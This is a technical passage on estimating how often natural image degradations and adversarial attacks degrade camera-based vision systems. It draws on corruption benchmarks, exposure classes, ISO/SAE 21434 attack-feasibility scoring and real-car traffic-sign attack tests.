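The seven models control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. The simulated tasks are household jobs such as putting a bowl on a plate. The tests use 22 disturbances, ten of them visual, at three strengths. Each strength has 200 runs, and each run is paired with an undisturbed run that has the same task and starting position.

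Covering part of the image was the worst disturbance on average, leaving the models with 32.7% of their normal success rate (range 22.8% to 44.2%). Motion blur left them with 45.9% on average, but individual models ranged from 2.3% to 68.6%. The table gives the absolute drops in percentage points for five of the models, calculated from the success rates Chen and colleagues report at the strongest setting.

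| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | UniVLA | GR00T-N1.7 | TBD-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the image covered | 85.0 | 75.5 | 71.0 | 74.5 | 76.5 |
| Motion blur | 90.5 | 96.5 | 78.0 | 42.0 | 31.0 |
| Defocus blur | 91.0 | 97.0 | 78.0 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| Camera shake | 67.5 | 73.5 | 51.5 | 63.5 | 53.5 |
| Compression | 29.5 | 37.5 | 74.0 | 30.0 | 30.5 |

Both kinds of blur do more harm than a covered image for the first three models, but far less harm for the other two. Compression does the least harm for four models, but it eliminates almost all of UniVLA's success. A team that used UniVLA's ranking for TBD-VLA would work on the wrong problems.

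Which corruption causes the larger drop can also change with intensity. At the mildest setting, covering the image lowered π0.5's performance by 10.5 points more than defocus blur did, but at the middle setting, defocus blur lowered it by 18 points more. A ranking therefore applies only to the intensity at which it was measured.

Even some mild disturbances caused oddly large drops, however. The five models lost between 22.5 and 33.5 points under the mildest compression, JPEG at quality 90, which is barely visible to a person. TBD-VLA lost 30 points at the mildest motion blur and only one more at the strongest. Perhaps the disturbed and undisturbed runs also differed in some way unrelated to the disturbance. If that difference lowered all the disturbed scores by a similar amount, it would inflate every drop but leave most of the order intact. Any team can check for such an offset by running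 its corruption program with the strength set to zero, which should produce a drop close to zero.

The worst corruptions seem to vary less between object detectors. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) covers 61 detectors and 25 corruptions. The detectors still gave reasonable results under most corruptions, but seemed to fail completely under fog and two kinds of motion blur from a set of simulations that account for scene depth. All the corruptions were at severity level 3, so the detectors may share these failures partly because the simulators are harsh. A published ranking is a sensible guide to what to test first, but it can't replace measurements on the team's own model.

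### When several factors change together

Standard corruption tests apply one defect at a time, but defects in real photographs rarely occur alone. In poor light, a camera can keep the shutter open longer, which blurs anything that moves; open the aperture wider, which puts more of the scene out of focus; or amplify the signal, which adds noise. Photographers call this trade-off the exposure triangle. Night photographs often have all three defects.

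This makes simple comparisons between real images misleading. Suppose a team has 500 daytime images, 10% of them noisy, and 500 night-time images, 90% of them noisy. A detector is right on 90% of clean daytime images and 88% of noisy ones. At night, it is right on 60% of clean images and 58% of noisy ones. Noise lowers accuracy by 2 points in either case. But because most of the noisy images are from the night and most of the clean ones are from the day, the detector is right on 61% of all noisy images and 87% of all clean ones. Comparing these two groups would give a drop of 26 points, most of which is due to darkness rather than noise.

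Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, offer a general way to separate such effects. The auditor first draws a diagram with an arrow from each factor to whatever it influences, for example from lighting to exposure time. The aim is to estimate a factor's average causal effect, which is how much accuracy would change if every image had one value of that factor instead of another, while the rest of the camera and scene responded as usual. The auditor then uses standard rules for causal diagrams to work out which other factors must be held fixed to avoid a false comparison. A second model is trained to predict from the recorded factors whether the vision system will be right. The auditor uses it to make two predictions per image, one for each value of the factor, and averages the differences, without having to retake the photographs.

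To check the estimates, the team invented ten diagrams with five corruptions each and applied the resulting mixtures to ImageNet photographs. Because these were simulations, the team could force one corruption on or off and measure its true effect. The estimates were wrong by less than 1 point on average for all three classifiers. Leaving out up to four arrows, or adding up to four false ones, increased the average error by less than half a point.

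The true effect of a corruption depends on which other corruptions are present. For the classifier ResNet50, shot noise (the graininess of images taken in low light) lowered accuracy by 19.0 points when it was the only corruption, and Gaussian blur lowered it by 10.6. In one of the simulated mixtures, shot noise lowered accuracy by 3.6 points and blur by 7.0, so the order reversed. The drop from impulse noise shrank from 29.1 points alone to 7.0 in the same mixture. One likely reason is that the other corruptions had already made the classifier wrong on many images, so those images couldn't add to the drop.

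A team that ranks conditions by testing each one in isolation may therefore get the wrong order for its own site. The causal method ranks conditions within a particular mixture, which is closer to what the team needs, but the ranking won't carry over to a site with a different mixture. So far the evidence for the method comes from simulations, because public datasets seldom include the camera settings for each image. A team with its own cameras could record the exposure time, aperture and amplification from the start. It would also need some noisy daytime images and some clean night-time ones, since no calculation can separate the effects of noise and darkness if the two always occur together.

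### Natural and adversarial changes on one system

Most studies test either bad conditions or attacks. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021), a case study for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, tested both on the same two classifiers of German traffic signs. The first, a network initially trained on general photographs, reached 99.0% accuracy. The second, a smaller network trained only on traffic signs, reached 97.4%.

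Their robustness score is the share of correctly classified images that stay correctly classified under every change within a given range. An image counts as a failure if the testers find even one rotation of up to 15 degrees that produces the wrong answer. Because this is a worst-case measure, its failure rate will usually be higher than an average performance drop, so the two are not comparable in a ranking.

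Both classifiers scored at least 93.9% for Gaussian noise, rotation, and changes of brightness and hue. When the testers could change each pixel separately by a small amount, as an attacker with access to the image data might, the smaller classifier withstood the changes on about half of the images and the more accurate one on almost none. Neither high accuracy nor good results in natural conditions predicted these failures. Stickers on the signs, which may be vandalism or an attack, also produced very low scores.

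Similar-sounding changes also gave different results. Both classifiers were robust when the whole image became lighter or darker, but much less so when some parts became lighter and others darker, as in partial shade. Combining two changes usually reduced robustness further. In one case, classification was robust to shifting for 94.7% of images and to rescaling for 93.0%, but to both together for only 85.5%.

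Berghoff and colleagues trained their classifiers with limited resources and expect carmakers' systems to do better. They also used few specialised attacks, and using more would probably lower the scores further. But the gap between natural and adversarial results is unlikely to be limited to traffic signs. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* found no correlation between detectors' robustness to attacks and to corruptions, although scores under the worst corruptions were so low that a relationship would have been hard to see. A team needs to measure the two separately, and neither measurement shows how likely anyone is to carry out an attack.

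### Do simulated drops match real ones?

Nearly all the figures so far come from simulated conditions. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared simulated and real conditions for segmentation. They tested models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in good weather, both on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at level 3 and on the real fog, rain, snow and darkness of ACDC. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across models, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

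| Simulated | Real | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 corruptions | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated snow was a good guide to performance in real snow, even though it doesn't look much like it. Simulated fog was a poor guide to performance in real fog, worse even than simulated frost. ImageNet-C's brightness corruption was, as expected, a poor guide to performance at night, because it makes pictures lighter.

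Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall figure that simulated corruptions are a reliable substitute for real ones. That is reasonable for choosing between models, but it doesn't follow for ranking conditions. Suppose three models score 60, 50 and 40% in simulated snow and 30, 20 and 10% in real snow. The simulated and real scores correlate perfectly, yet the simulation understates every drop by 30 points. If simulated fog were accurate, the team would rank snow too low.

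The correlations may also overstate how well the simulations match real conditions, because some models score higher than others on almost any test. Correlating the drops instead of the scores would remove some of this effect. The most useful study for a planner would measure one model's drops under a dozen simulated conditions and their real counterparts, then compare the two rankings. The real images would need reference images from the same streets in good weather. Otherwise, the drop measured for snow, for example, would include the effects of a different city and camera. Until a team has made that comparison for its own system, it should be most wary of simulated drops for fog and darkness.

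## How often does each natural condition occur?

To find out how likely each condition is, a team needs the system's operational profile, the probability distribution of its inputs in real use. For planning, this can be as simple as a list of situations with the share of images that comes from each.

Even a system's overall accuracy depends on the profile. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester would measure 94% accuracy with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% with 100 cats and 900 dogs. Both figures are correct for their test sets, but a customer in Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about three to four, would get 90.7%. The same thing happens if one tester of a car's camera works mostly on dry days and another mostly on wet ones.

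### Adding up failures cell by cell

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use the operational profile to estimate the probability of misclassification per input, which is the chance that the classifier gets the next image wrong. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the space of possible inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct answer. The smallest distance between two examples of different classes sets the limit on size.
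2. Estimate the probability that the next input falls in each cell. They put a small smooth bump on every recorded input, add up the bumps and read off the height at the cell's centre.
3. Estimate each cell's failure rate by running the classifier on random inputs from the cell.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the products.

If p1 is the probability of the first cell and f1 is its failure rate, then:

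probability of misclassification = p1 × f1 + p2 × f2 + p3 × f3 + …

In the first case study, each input is a point in a square divided into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. The average failure rate was 0.30% with every cell counted equally, but 0.49% with the cells weighted by the profile. The classifier made most of its mistakes near the border between the two classes, where inputs were also most common. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the weighting reduced the estimate from 10.7% to 3.7%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it made little difference (23.8% against 23.4%).

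The number of cells multiplies with every added dimension. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even two brightness ranges per pixel would make 2^784 cells, a number with 237 digits. For the image experiments, Zhao and colleagues therefore used a neural network to compress each image to 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. They divided the compressed space into cells and tested only the most probable ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the reported 6.74 seconds per cell, testing the CIFAR-10 cells one after another would take about 43 hours.

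The method is weakest where data are scarce. If a cell contains no labelled example, Zhao and colleagues treat the classifier's majority answer as correct, so a classifier that is consistently wrong there gets a perfect score. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier does very badly in some regions. A rare condition such as snow could easily be one of those regions. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) extended the method in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* and tried it on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle.

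A planner can keep the sum but use much larger cells, one for each situation on the list. The cells must not overlap, so "rain" and "night" become four situations: dry day, dry night, rainy day and rainy night. Suppose a delivery van works 1,000 hours a year, 300 of them at night and 100 in rain, and that 40 of the rainy hours are at night. The failure rates here are invented.

| Situation | Share of hours | Failure rate | Product |
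|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 64% | 1% | 0.64% |
| Wet day | 6% | 2% | 0.12% |
| Dry night | 26% | 3% | 0.78% |
| Wet night | 4% | 20% | 0.80% |

The total is 2.34%, and wet nights account for about a third of it despite making up only 4% of the hours.

### Hours or encounters?

The table is in hours, which is a poor unit if failures only matter when somebody is in the way. Suppose a vehicle works in a factory yard for 2,000 hours a year, 20 of them in fog. The fog usually comes early in the morning, when the day shift arrives on foot, so thirty people an hour cross the vehicle's path in fog, compared with five an hour the rest of the time. Fog then accounts for 1% of the hours but 5.7% of the crossings (600 of 10,500). If people mostly stayed indoors in fog and only one an hour crossed, fog would account for 0.2% of the crossings.

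*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) allows exposure to be stated either as a rate, such as once an hour, or as a share of driving time, such as 1%. Glare that appears once an hour for 36 seconds takes up 1% of driving time, but so do 36 one-second flashes an hour, so the share alone doesn't show how often glare occurs. When a detector fails mainly in the first moments of a condition, as it might when a car leaves a tunnel, the team should count occurrences. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) describes how to count encounters in recorded drives by tagging what each object is doing and searching for the combination of tags that defines the situation.

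ISO 21448, a standard for carmakers, covers hazards from systems that work as designed but still fail, for instance by not recognising something. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, explain that the standard separates the triggering condition, such as fog, from the scenario in which harm can follow, such as a person crossing. Anyone who argues that a risk is low because the scenario is rare must account for how the condition and the scenario depend on each other.

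An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in a vehicle's electronics and sorts exposure into five classes. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, reproduces the class descriptions in a 2018 report on automated lane centring. The percentages are the standard's rough guide for situations measured by duration.

| Class | Description | Share of operating time |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Incredible | none given |
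| E1 | Very low probability | none given |
| E2 | Low probability | under 1% |
| E3 | Medium probability | 1 to 10% |
| E4 | High probability | over 10% |

The yard's fog is on the border between E2 and E3 when measured by hours, but well inside E3 when measured by crossings. The classes are also too coarse for a detailed ranking, since E4 includes conditions present 11% of the time and conditions present 90% of the time. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes that an analyst can look up the class for many driving situations in tables from the German carmakers' association VDA.

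A class from such a table usually describes the driving situation, not the trigger. City driving may be E4 even if fog in the city is rare. ISO 21448 adds to the confusion by adopting the word "exposure" without redefining it, then using it in a note for the probability of meeting a triggering condition, as *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out. A team should write down whether it has estimated exposure to the driving situation or to the trigger.

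### Where the frequencies come from

Weather records are the easiest place to start, because a nearby airport may have decades of hourly visibility and rainfall data. But they describe conditions at the airport, and a valley road ten kilometres away may have much more fog. They also don't cover the state of the camera's lens. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) notes that moisture from fog can collect on the lens, and it may stay there after the fog has lifted.

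Logs from the vehicles or the site cover the right places and hours. Reichenbächer and colleagues argue that carmakers need data from customers' own cars, because isolated roadside observation may not be representative. They are working on ways to condense the recordings, since storage, bandwidth and privacy limit what a car can send. Even a complete log covers only the trips that people made. If drivers stay at home when it snows, their logs will understate how often a robotaxi that still operates will drive in snow. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) also warns that data from human drivers may not reflect what automated vehicles encounter, because the two may drive differently.

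Maintenance records are useful for estimating how often dirty lenses, loose mounts and failing sensors occur. They normally give the date of the repair but not the date the problem began. Suppose technicians cleaned a camera 12 times last year. It would have been dirty for 3% of the year if the dirt had been there for one day before each cleaning, or 33% if it had been there for ten. The records also omit dirt that nobody noticed or that rain washed off.

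The last source is stored footage, which a classifier can label by condition. *Physically Interpretable Probabilistic Domain Characterization* (2024) estimates the distribution of weather from the images of a car's front camera, although all its experiments use images from a driving simulator. Real footage may be a biased sample if the system keeps only the clips around an alarm, and the classifier's own mistakes can swamp a rare condition. Suppose fog is present in 1% of frames, and the classifier flags 90% of foggy frames and 2% of clear ones. It will flag 2.9% of all frames, nearly three times the true share. The team can correct for this:

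true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With these numbers, the formula gives 1% again. But if the team estimates the false-alarm rate at 2.5% instead of 2%, the formula gives 0.4%. To find the two rates, someone has to check a sample of foggy and clear frames by hand, and for a rare condition the sample of clear frames needs to be large.

### How often are cameras in use degraded?

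Published measurements are scarce, even from 2025 and 2026. Recent studies mostly examine how a degradation affects a system, and rarely how often it happens. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026), for example, compares a camera-health score with a detector's performance as the image gets worse. A fleet could log such a score and publish the results, but the log would be more useful for some conditions than for others, because the score's correlation with detector performance was 0.95 for fog and haze and only 0.25 for a partly covered lens.

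Some figures come from Tessie, a third-party service that tracks alerts in Tesla cars. Its page *APP w210 camObstrcted* gives a "live incidence rate" of 0.06% for an alert about a blocked front camera, and *APP w334 frontCameraOccluded* gives less than 0.01% for an alert about a persistent blockage. Neither page specifies whether these are percentages of cars, drives or hours. The first alert appears only if the camera is blocked when the driver tries to engage Autopilot, so it misses blockages on other drives.

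Carmakers' own systems also miss some obstructed lenses. Volvo Cars tells owners that the car may detect dirt, ice or water on a lens "in some cases". Consumer Reports' testers say they have often seen rain block a reversing camera or ice shut down adaptive cruise control, but they give no rate. This evidence is too weak to use in a ranking.

A team can get a better figure from its own cameras with little work. A camera that saves one frame at a random moment in every hour will collect 8,760 frames in a year. At five seconds each, a person could label them in about 12 hours.

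### When a condition has never appeared

Suppose the team has logged 300 hours without any fog. The true share of foggy hours need not be zero. If it is p, and the hours are independent, the chance of seeing no fog in n hours is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n for small p

By the rule of three, if fog appears in none of 300 hours, the 95% upper bound on its frequency is about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 hours without fog. If fog appeared in one of the 300 hours, the bound would be about 1.6%.

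Consecutive hours are not independent, because fog and clear weather both tend to last for hours. Three hundred consecutive hours cover only twelve and a half days. If the team counts days instead, twelve days without fog give an upper bound of about 22% on the share of days with fog, which is hardly informative.

Seasonal variation is a bigger problem. Suppose a site has fog for 4% of the hours from October to January and none in the rest of the year, which is about 1.3% of the whole year. A team that logs 300 clear hours in June will calculate an upper bound of 1%, which is below the yearly share and only a quarter of the October to January share. More clear hours in June would lower the bound further and make the error worse. The team needs hours from every season, or a long weather record that shows how June compares with the other months.

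The rule of three also doesn't use what the team already knows. In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) start from a range of prior estimates and update each with the data. Suppose nearby weather stations suggest that fog is present for between 0.5% and 4% of hours, and the team gives this estimate the same weight as 100 hours of its own observations. The estimate then counts as between 0.5 and 4 foggy hours out of 100. After 300 fog-free hours spread over the year, the range becomes 0.5/400 to 4/400, or about 0.1% to 1%. A wide range means the team needs more data before it relies on the condition's place in the ranking.

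### Conditions that come together

Conditions often share a cause. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* describes how, at night, fog scatters light back towards the camera and veils the image. Darkness, fog, glare and a wet lens can therefore all occur together. A team that estimates the frequency of each condition separately and multiplies them can be badly wrong about how often they coincide.

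The delivery van spends 30% of its hours at night and 10% in rain. Multiplying these shares gives 3% for rain at night, but the true share is 4% because the van meets more of its rain in the months with long nights. If headlights reflecting off the wet road cause glare in 35 of the 40 rainy night hours each year and at no other time, glare is present for 3.5% of all hours. Multiplying all three shares gives 0.1% for night, rain and glare together, or about one hour a year, when the true figure is 35 hours.

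Assuming that conditions always overlap can be wrong too. *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for hazard analysis with language models, includes a simple rule for comparison. The rule lowers the exposure class by one step, whether there is bad weather, low visibility or both. This makes sense for fog and low visibility, which are nearly the same thing, but it overstates exposure when the two conditions seldom coincide.

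The most direct solution is to record all the conditions for each hour in the same row of the log and count the combinations. But five factors with two values each, such as day or night and highway or urban road, already give Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues 32 combinations. A year of hourly frames would average 274 per combination, but the rarest might have none. With far more data, a team can fit a joint distribution, as *Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (2025) does with about 18 million recorded driving scenarios.

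Wiesbrock's method is meant for teams without such data. The modeller enters the frequency of each condition and describes how one depends on another, for example that summer is warmer than winter. An algorithm then computes a joint distribution that fits both. The accuracy of the result depends on these descriptions. A modeller who treats glare as independent of rain and darkness will still estimate that the three occur together for one hour a year instead of 35.

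## How should the likelihood of an attack be judged?

A team can estimate how often fog occurs because fog doesn't depend on what the team does. But an attacker may adapt to the team's defences. If the team trains its model to ignore stickers on road signs, an attacker who learns of this can switch to a method the team never tested.

### Why a fixed probability can mislead

Security planners often use a formula much like the one for weather:

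risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Risk can be calculated as threat × vulnerability × consequence, where threat is the probability that somebody attempts an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. The US Department of Homeland Security has used this formula to set priorities for protecting infrastructure from terrorists. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objects that it ignores correlations between the three terms. For example, if attackers look for weak targets, the threat is highest where the vulnerability is highest.

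Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how an attacker who sees a ranking of likely attacks can make it wrong. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender is probably ready for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail, so he chooses the third. The two attacks ranked most likely now have a probability of zero. A less confident attacker might copy whatever the experts put first, in which case a randomly ordered list would have predicted his choice just as well.

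Keeping the list secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In another invented example, an attacker chooses between attack A, with a 30% chance of success, and attack B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the toll to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for both. B looks like the attacker's better option, which is a reason to spend the whole budget on it, but an attacker who can find out beforehand that B will fail will switch to A. The table gives the resulting expected deaths.

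| What the attacker can find out first | Whole budget on B | Budget split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether A and B will each work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The last row assumes that the attacker prefers A if both will work and doesn't attack if neither will. Brown and Cox advise defenders to consider everything the attacker might know and choose the plan with the least bad worst case, which here means splitting the budget. The advice suits computer vision because anyone can buy a car or a security camera and experiment on it in private.

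Incident records can also mislead. Brown and Cox imagine a defender whose records show that attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and those of type B only 11%. The defender doesn't know that skilled attackers nearly always chose A and unskilled ones usually chose B. Skilled attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while unskilled attackers succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. Strengthening the defences against A would therefore push both groups towards B, which works better for them. The defender would be attributing to the type of attack a difference caused by the attackers' skill, which is the same mistake as blaming noise for errors caused by darkness.

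### Why a team still needs an estimate

In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answer a letter from Ezell, one of the analysts they had criticised. Ezell objects that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox reply that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Both replies are sound, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula gives bad advice in practice.

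A more practical defence of estimates is that somebody has to divide the budget, and any division implies a view of which attacks matter. Splitting the budget as a hedge still relies on the 30% and 60% chances of success, and it leads to 60,000 more expected deaths if the attacker can't do any useful research. If the only doubt is whether he can investigate B, splitting is better when the probability that he can is above 62.5%, so the defender only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below that figure.

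Cox's alternative also depends on judgement. He recommends working out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then choosing the defence that leaves the defender best off. This requires a team to make assumptions about the attacker's goals and available methods.

### Rating the effort that an attack needs

Carmakers can avoid guessing how often attacks will happen by estimating how much effort each one takes. ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles published in 2021, calls this attack feasibility and rates it from very low to high. The standard does not prescribe a method, but an annex gives three examples. The most detailed awards points for five factors, and more points mean a harder attack. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list the example values:

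| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, made to order 7, several kinds made to order 9 |

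A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Elapsed time includes both finding and exploiting the weakness. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023) explain in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* that the window of opportunity covers the type of access and how long the attacker needs it.

Two example attacks show how the points work. In one, somebody places a printed object in the scene to mislead a car's camera. In the other, somebody digitally alters the images between the camera and the model, which requires access to the car's electronics. The points below are illustrative. Breier and Hou rate attacks on electronics and warn that the factors need a separate interpretation for attacks that deceive a sensor.

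| Factor | Printed object: first attacker | Printed object: imitator | Digital change: first attacker | Digital change: imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 4 | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Window | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 11 (high) | 1 (high) | 46 (very low) | 18 (medium) |

The printed object gets a higher feasibility rating mainly because a public road is easy to reach and a printer is ordinary equipment. The digital change becomes much easier once somebody has published a method, but an attacker who copies it still needs time alone with another person's car. If a flaw in the car's internet connection let the attacker in remotely, most of the difficulty points for access and equipment would disappear, and the feasibility rating would rise to high.

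These ratings can depend heavily on a single estimate. Suppose the first attacker needs six months rather than one to find a printed pattern that works on a particular car. The time score rises from 4 to 17, the total rises from 11 to 24, and the feasibility falls from high to low. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe an older scheme from the EVITA research project that gives six months 10 points instead of 17. The total would then be 17, in the middle of EVITA's scale. A team should therefore record the reason for each score and treat a total near a boundary as uncertain.

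The five factors don't include motive, so a high rating means that an attack is easy, even if nobody has a reason to carry it out. EVITA lists possible motives separately, including insurance fraud, gaining a reputation as a hacker and getting a clear road ahead. A team can write the most plausible motive beside each rating, at least to identify attacks with no obvious motive.

### How the standard's examples treat physical attacks

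The standard's other two example methods are quicker. One rates feasibility only by how close the attacker must get: high for an attack over a network, medium for one from an adjacent network, low for one that needs local access, and very low for one that needs physical access. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) summarises the principle as the more remote the attack, the more feasible it is.

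The other method borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade software flaws:

exploitability = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V depends on how the attacker reaches the target, C on the complexity of the attack, P on the privileges it requires and U on whether a user must act. V is 0.20 for physical access, and the other three multiply to at most 0.556, so a physical attack can score at most 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.556, or 0.91. Since any score up to 1.05 counts as very low, both methods rate every physical attack as very low.

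Breier and Hou object that the device's security then makes no difference to the rating. A secret key that is shared by a fleet and that anyone could copy through an open connector gets the same rating as a key inside a well-tested security chip.

The points method can distinguish these, but its results vary with the assumed attacker. For one attack on a car's start-up checks, Breier and Hou give the first attacker 27 points, which means very low feasibility. An imitator who owns the car scores 11 (high feasibility), one who works in a garage scores 15 (medium), and a stranger scores 21 (low). They recommend rating the imitator, because cars can stay in service for well over a decade and published methods spread in that time. They also recommend assuming the widest access any relevant attacker could have.

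The two quicker methods don't make clear how to classify an attack that uses a printed object. The attacker has to visit the roadside but never touches the car. If a team counts this as physical access, the attack gets the lowest rating, whereas the points in the table above give it the highest. The headlamp example that Marques and colleagues take from the standard has a similar gap. The system uses a camera to detect approaching cars so that the headlamps can dim, but in both of the threats they analyse, the attacker connects over Bluetooth and fakes or blocks messages inside the vehicle. Neither threat involves putting something misleading in front of the camera. For a vision system, the points method is the better one to start with, provided that the team rates more than one kind of attacker.

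### Counting only attacks that work and go unnoticed

Feasibility ratings describe effort but do not give the chance that an attempt causes harm. Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, estimate that chance for changes to digital images. They count an attack only if it changes the model's output and nobody detects it:

probability of damage = probability of success × probability that a successful attack goes undetected

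Their example is a social media site that blocks prohibited images. Somebody who wants to upload one must alter it enough to pass the filter, but not so much that a moderator notices. The tester simulates this person in four steps:

1. Take a sample of the images that the attacker would want to alter.
2. Run every attack method that the attacker could plausibly use on each image. Random changes are not enough, because a real attacker would search for effective ones.
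3. For each image, keep the smallest change that alters the model's output.
4. Show the altered images to the detector, which may be a person, and count those that pass. Dividing by the size of the original sample gives the probability of damage.

Accounting for the attacks that moderators catch can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose attacks succeed on 600 of 1,000 images for the first model, but moderators catch 480 of them. The probability of damage is 120/1,000, or 12%. For the second model, attacks succeed on 400 of 1,000 images, but moderators catch 160, so the probability of damage is 24%. The second model would still score better on a benchmark that counted successful attacks and ignored moderation.

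Checking every altered image by hand takes a lot of work, and the images change with each model. Klemenc and Trittenbach suggest estimating once how the chance of detection depends on the size of the change, then reusing that estimate. This works only if larger changes are easier to notice, which is doubtful for printed objects, since passers-by may take a large poster for an advertisement. On the road, a person also has to notice the attack in time to prevent the harm, so counting how many people find a sticker suspicious after studying a photograph would overstate the protection that human detection provides.

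The result is a probability per attempt and does not include how often people try the attack. A team can still use it to calculate how many attempts would make the attack as harmful as another problem. Suppose fog causes six failures a year, and each attempted attack has a 12% probability of causing an equally harmful failure. The attack would cause as many failures as fog, on average, if people attempted it 50 times a year. If the team thinks even five attempts a year unlikely, fog is the larger problem. Following Brown and Cox, the team should then ask whether a published method or a change in its own defences could push the number of attempts past 50.

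### Tests on commercial cars

Attacks that succeed in a laboratory may fail on a complete product. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, and reported that altered signs could consistently fool a car in real driving conditions. Later tests on more cars gave less alarming results.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to stop four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 from recognising stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, NDSS security conference, 2025). They reproduced three published attacks, designing each against two publicly available detectors without access to the cars' software. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits (one did both), which made 30 combinations of attack,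 detector, car and sign. The team drove each combination three times at 5 mph, on sunny afternoons in an empty rooftop car park.

The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved the stop-sign function of the same car. No attack on speed limit signs worked, even on that car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original studies moved their attacks from one model to another.

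Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success. An attack that worked 60% of the time would still fail all three runs in about 6% of cases. The tests also measured whether the car displayed the sign, not whether it would have braked. The researchers tested patterns designed for other detectors, whereas a determined attacker could buy the car and keep adjusting the pattern until it worked.

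One possible reason for the failures is that three of the four cars remembered signs. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the place where it had been. The three cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a real sign from such a car has to succeed at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, while an attack that uses a fake sign works if the car recognises it once.

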